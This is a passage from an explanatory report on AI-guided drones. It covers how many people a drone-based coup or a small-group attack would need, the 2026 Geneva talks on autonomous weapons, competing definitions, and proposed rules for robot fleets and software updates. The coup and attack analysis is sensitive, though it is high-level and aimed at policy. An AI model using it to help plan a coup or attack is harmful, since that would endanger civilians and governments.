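| AI also does half of the other work, such as planning routes | 50 | 1,150 | 1,200 |

Replacing nearly all the pilots cuts the staff by less than a third. Most of the people who remain in the last row would do physical work, such as loading and repairs, and only better robot manipulation could replace them.

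Autonomy saves more labor by reducing the number of drones needed. If each target takes one or two AI-guided drones instead of eight or nine, as CSIS found, hitting 100 targets would take about 150 drones instead of 850. At the Lyptsi ratio of people to drones, that would require about 500 people instead of 2,800. Having one supervisor for every 20 drones would reduce the total to about 350 people.

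### Could the remaining people stop a coup?

A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so "a few battalions" means between one and three thousand people. A force of 1,000 remotely piloted drones needs about as many people. With the weapons of 2026, a plotter who relied on drones would therefore still need many people to cooperate, although autonomy could reduce the number to a few hundred for a short list of targets.

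But the people behind drones have less chance to refuse than soldiers in the street. A soldier decides whether to fire while looking at the crowd, but a mechanic charges batteries the day before, perhaps believing that the drones are for an exercise. A mechanic who later finds out can refuse to charge more batteries, but can't recall the drones that have already left. Coups can succeed or fail within a day, so this refusal might come too late.

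Slow progress in robot manipulation would matter more after a coup has seized power. New rulers have to keep buildings, guard prisoners and make officials obey for months, which takes people or much better robots. A coup can survive these months if most of the army and civil service accept that it has already succeeded. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success. Armed drones over the capital might create that impression, even if they could never have fought the whole army.

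Remote control also lets some outsiders block the use of these machines. Ukraine's ground robots depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service, and Noone reports that Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals in February 2026. A company could cut off coup plotters in the same way. Fully autonomous machines would not need the link, but Noone adds that even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground at the Ukrainian front. City streets are much easier, as robotaxis have shown, so outsiders may lose this ability to block the machines in capitals first.

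Forethought proposes safeguards that do not depend on robots remaining poor at manipulation. It recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, that armies buy those systems from several independent suppliers, and that weapons have an off switch that works separately from their AI. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A rule that a soldier must approve each shot, like Ukraine's, does little against a coup if all those soldiers take orders from the plotter.

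For now, armed drones and robots would be most useful to a faction that already has some soldiers. The machines could watch roads, block reinforcements and kill leaders while the soldiers made arrests. An outsider who hacked the same machines could throw a government into chaos but would have nobody to take over the ministries.

### What small groups have done with drones

A small group that only wants to kill or frighten people doesn't need robots that can do manual tasks. Islamic State dropped small munitions from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016–17. In 2018, drones carrying explosives went off near a parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He survived, as did Iraq's prime minister when explosive drones struck his home in 2021.

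Other attacks have been far deadlier. In October 2023, drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed more than 80 people. No group claimed responsibility. Two days later, Hamas used drones to disable observation posts on the Gaza border, but still needed many fighters on the ground to seize hostages. In January 2024, an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan.

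None of these attacks is known to have used AI targeting, so small groups can evidently kill many people without it. AI would help them mainly by reducing the training they need, making the jammers that bodyguards use to protect leaders less effective, and letting a few people launch many drones at once.

The most important advantage of autonomous drones for a small group is probably that it wouldn't need a pilot for each one. When Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones in June 2025, each drone had its own operator, according to Zelensky. Few small groups could find 117 trained pilots they trusted. Drones that flew themselves would remove that obstacle, but the Ukrainian attack also took an intelligence service about a year and a half to prepare.

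AI targeting helps less with an assassination. The attackers still have to find out where the victim will be, and the victim can stay indoors or travel in an armoured car. Recognising one person from a fast-moving drone is also harder than recognising a type of vehicle, and a mistake would kill a stranger and alert the real target.

### What limits a small group

A group of 20 people working at the Lyptsi ratio could run about six drones in one coordinated attack, or eight or nine if one person could supervise them all. But this ratio is a poor guide to how many drones the group could prepare in advance, because they could work for months and then attack once. A long campaign would be much harder, because after the first attack the police would be looking for the people running it.

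Explosives are a much bigger obstacle. Governments restrict them and watch for suspicious purchases, making them is dangerous, and each extra supplier or helper might reveal the plot. AI guidance solves none of these problems. Groups with a state sponsor, such as several of the militias that Iran has armed, can avoid many of them, which is one reason their attacks have been larger and more frequent than those of isolated plotters.

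A small group would also find it harder than an army to replace lost drones. Ukraine can lose thousands a month because hundreds of companies supply more. A group that has to buy parts quietly may get only one serious attempt, and it cannot test its weapons as often or as openly as an army can. The attack would be the first time its software ran in real weather and against real defences, and a shared fault could make every drone miss.

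Defence against drones depends heavily on warning. Soldiers at the Ukrainian front expect drones every hour and have nets, jammers and interceptors ready. Most cities have nothing comparable outside a few guarded sites. Against drones that need no pilot, cities would have to rely mainly on interceptors and physical barriers, which are expensive to keep ready everywhere, and on finding plots while the plotters are still buying explosives and assembling drones.

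## The 2026 Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments can also try to restrict autonomous drones by law. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as booby traps, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

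### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker during the week. The article appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, and some details of the closed-door sessions come from delegates talking in the hallways.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
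|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
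| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The phrase "consider and formulate" comes from the experts' previous mandate. In 2023, states asked them for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the *Final report* of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025). The new mandate goes slightly further, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the main dispute was over whether the rules would be binding, and the new mandate, like the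 old one, leaves that open.

### A veto for every state

Consensus means that a decision fails if any one of the 128 parties objects. Russia has used this power repeatedly. It blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and in the early hours of Saturday it reportedly rejected both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that two years earlier, Russia would confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the role of observers, so states met informally instead.

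The convention's protocols are optional, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then refused to join. But blocking the talks benefits an objector more, because it also stops the others from setting a standard that might later embarrass states that don't join.

The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Guardian coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A 2003 protocol covers only unexploded munitions left over from wars. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

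When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and they finished it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. Most governments could join a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but the countries that build most of these weapons probably wouldn't.

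### What each side argued

Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm they expect to cause against the military advantage. Russia also cited its 2024 paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that both countries are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions.

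Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In October, 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations across three sessions in 2027.

The size of the majority depends on what states are counted as supporting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist says that total includes states that were only open to negotiating one. Only about half as many had signed up to the Irish group's strict timetable, and the United Kingdom was not among them.

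Russia is right that existing law already covers a good deal. The Zaporizhzhia strike may well have been unlawful whether a person or a machine chose the propane tank. But a commander has to judge the likely harm before an attack, and users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will hit, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. A commander who sends a drone to search a whole district for an hour can estimate the harm only very roughly. Existing law sets no maximum search area or time, but a new treaty could set limits on both.

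### One drone under several definitions

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and United Nations guidance is very similar. The 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input (DefenseScoop, 2023).

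Suppose an operator marks one square kilometre on a map, tells a drone to attack lorries there, and launches it. The drone finds three lorries and picks one to attack. The table compares this drone with others that could use the same airframe and camera.

| How the drone works | ICRC and UN definitions | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks a lorry on the screen and the software follows it | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
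| The software proposes a lorry and waits for approval | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The operator picks the area, the software picks the lorry, and the operator can call off the attack | Autonomous, at least if the operator does not step in | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| The operator picks the area, the software picks the lorry, and there is no radio link | Autonomous | Autonomous |

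The last two US answers are open to dispute. The directive also counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and a developer could argue that "lorries in this square kilometre" is such a group. If this argument succeeded, the weapon would be exempt from the reviews by senior officials that the directive generally requires before an autonomous weapon is developed and again before it is used. Just Security, a law and policy journal, doubts that the Pentagon's categories are precise enough for different kinds of target group. The developer's argument is fairly strong for three lorries that the operator has just seen on video, but much weaker for any lorry that might drive into the area during the next hour.

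Changing the software settings could turn the drone in the second row into the one in the fourth, so inspectors would struggle to verify a ban by looking at drones before an attack. Wreckage can reveal more, as it reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

The US definition also affects how weapons commanded by an AI system are classified. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped "human", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive still defines an operator as a person. An AI system that chose targets for a fleet of remotely controlled drones would therefore not count as their operator, and the drones would still count as autonomous weapons.

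CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a broader definition that treats the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would make it easier to regulate software that uses one machine to find a target and another to attack it.

### Slow talks and fast deployment

The experts took three years to produce the report they adopted on 4 September 2026. They now have two more years to draft an instrument. If states then agree on a binding protocol, it will take effect six months after 20 of them accept it. The ban on blinding lasers took almost three years to go from agreement to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol agreed at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031 and bind only the states that had joined.

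AI guidance went from a small share of Ukraine's drones to mass use in about two years, which is also how long the experts now have for drafting. The Ukrainian government says people still approve the targets, so most of these strikes would fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. Activists cited by ABC News say drones that can strike independently have been used only occasionally. There may still be time to act before such weapons become common, but armies already have much of the hardware.

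US policy is also moving faster than the talks. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, its aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) raised concerns about shorter testing and weaker human judgement over the use of force. In the autumn, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026).

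*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate panel has backed its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, so not all American pressure is for speed. The panel's approval does not make the rules law.

### A verbal understanding between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released afterwards contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). That is a general principle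 and does not specify who approves a strike.

Even if written down, Bessent's version would leave it unclear whether the drone attack over the square kilometre was prohibited. A human was involved in that attack, since somebody chose the area and launched the drone. To rule it out, the two governments would have to specify that a person must approve each target. An understanding between them could still be useful, because they can act without waiting for 126 others. But it would not bind Russia or Ukraine, whose armies are using AI-guided drones now.

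### Rules for robots that are not weapons

The Geneva mandate covers weapons, so it would not apply to a robot that can repair a power station, even though an AI system's ability to keep running without people depends more on such robots than on weapons. The US directive also excludes unarmed platforms.

Some civilian rules come closer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within a defined task and space. This suits a robot arm on a production line but is harder to apply to a humanoid sold for any task. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. These risks include a model killing people without meaningful human oversight, which could cover a model acting through robots.

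Company frameworks mostly focus on what models can do or help people do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A robot could become relevant to any of these, but the framework does not track general physical skill as a separate category.

None of these rules sets a threshold for how much essential work machines may do before extra safeguards apply. A government could start by collecting the figure Cotra wants, which is how many people the AI supply chain still needs each year. It could also require large robot fleets to have an off switch that works separately from their AI, as Forethought proposes for weapons. And it could limit how many robots one company can update at once.

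Slow progress in robot manipulation probably leaves enough time to pass national laws of this kind. Companies would need several years to build ten million humanoids even after solving manipulation, while California introduced and passed SB 53 within a single year. That may not be enough time for a treaty that needs everyone's consent, since the talks on autonomous weapons are already in their 14th year. Chinese companies ship nearly all humanoids, so only China's laws can cover most of the factories, though other governments can set conditions on the robots they import.

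Rules on software updates are the most urgent, because they need to be in place before robots become capable. If better software is all that existing robots lack, a company could give millions of them new abilities overnight, and a law that applied only to new models would not cover those robots.
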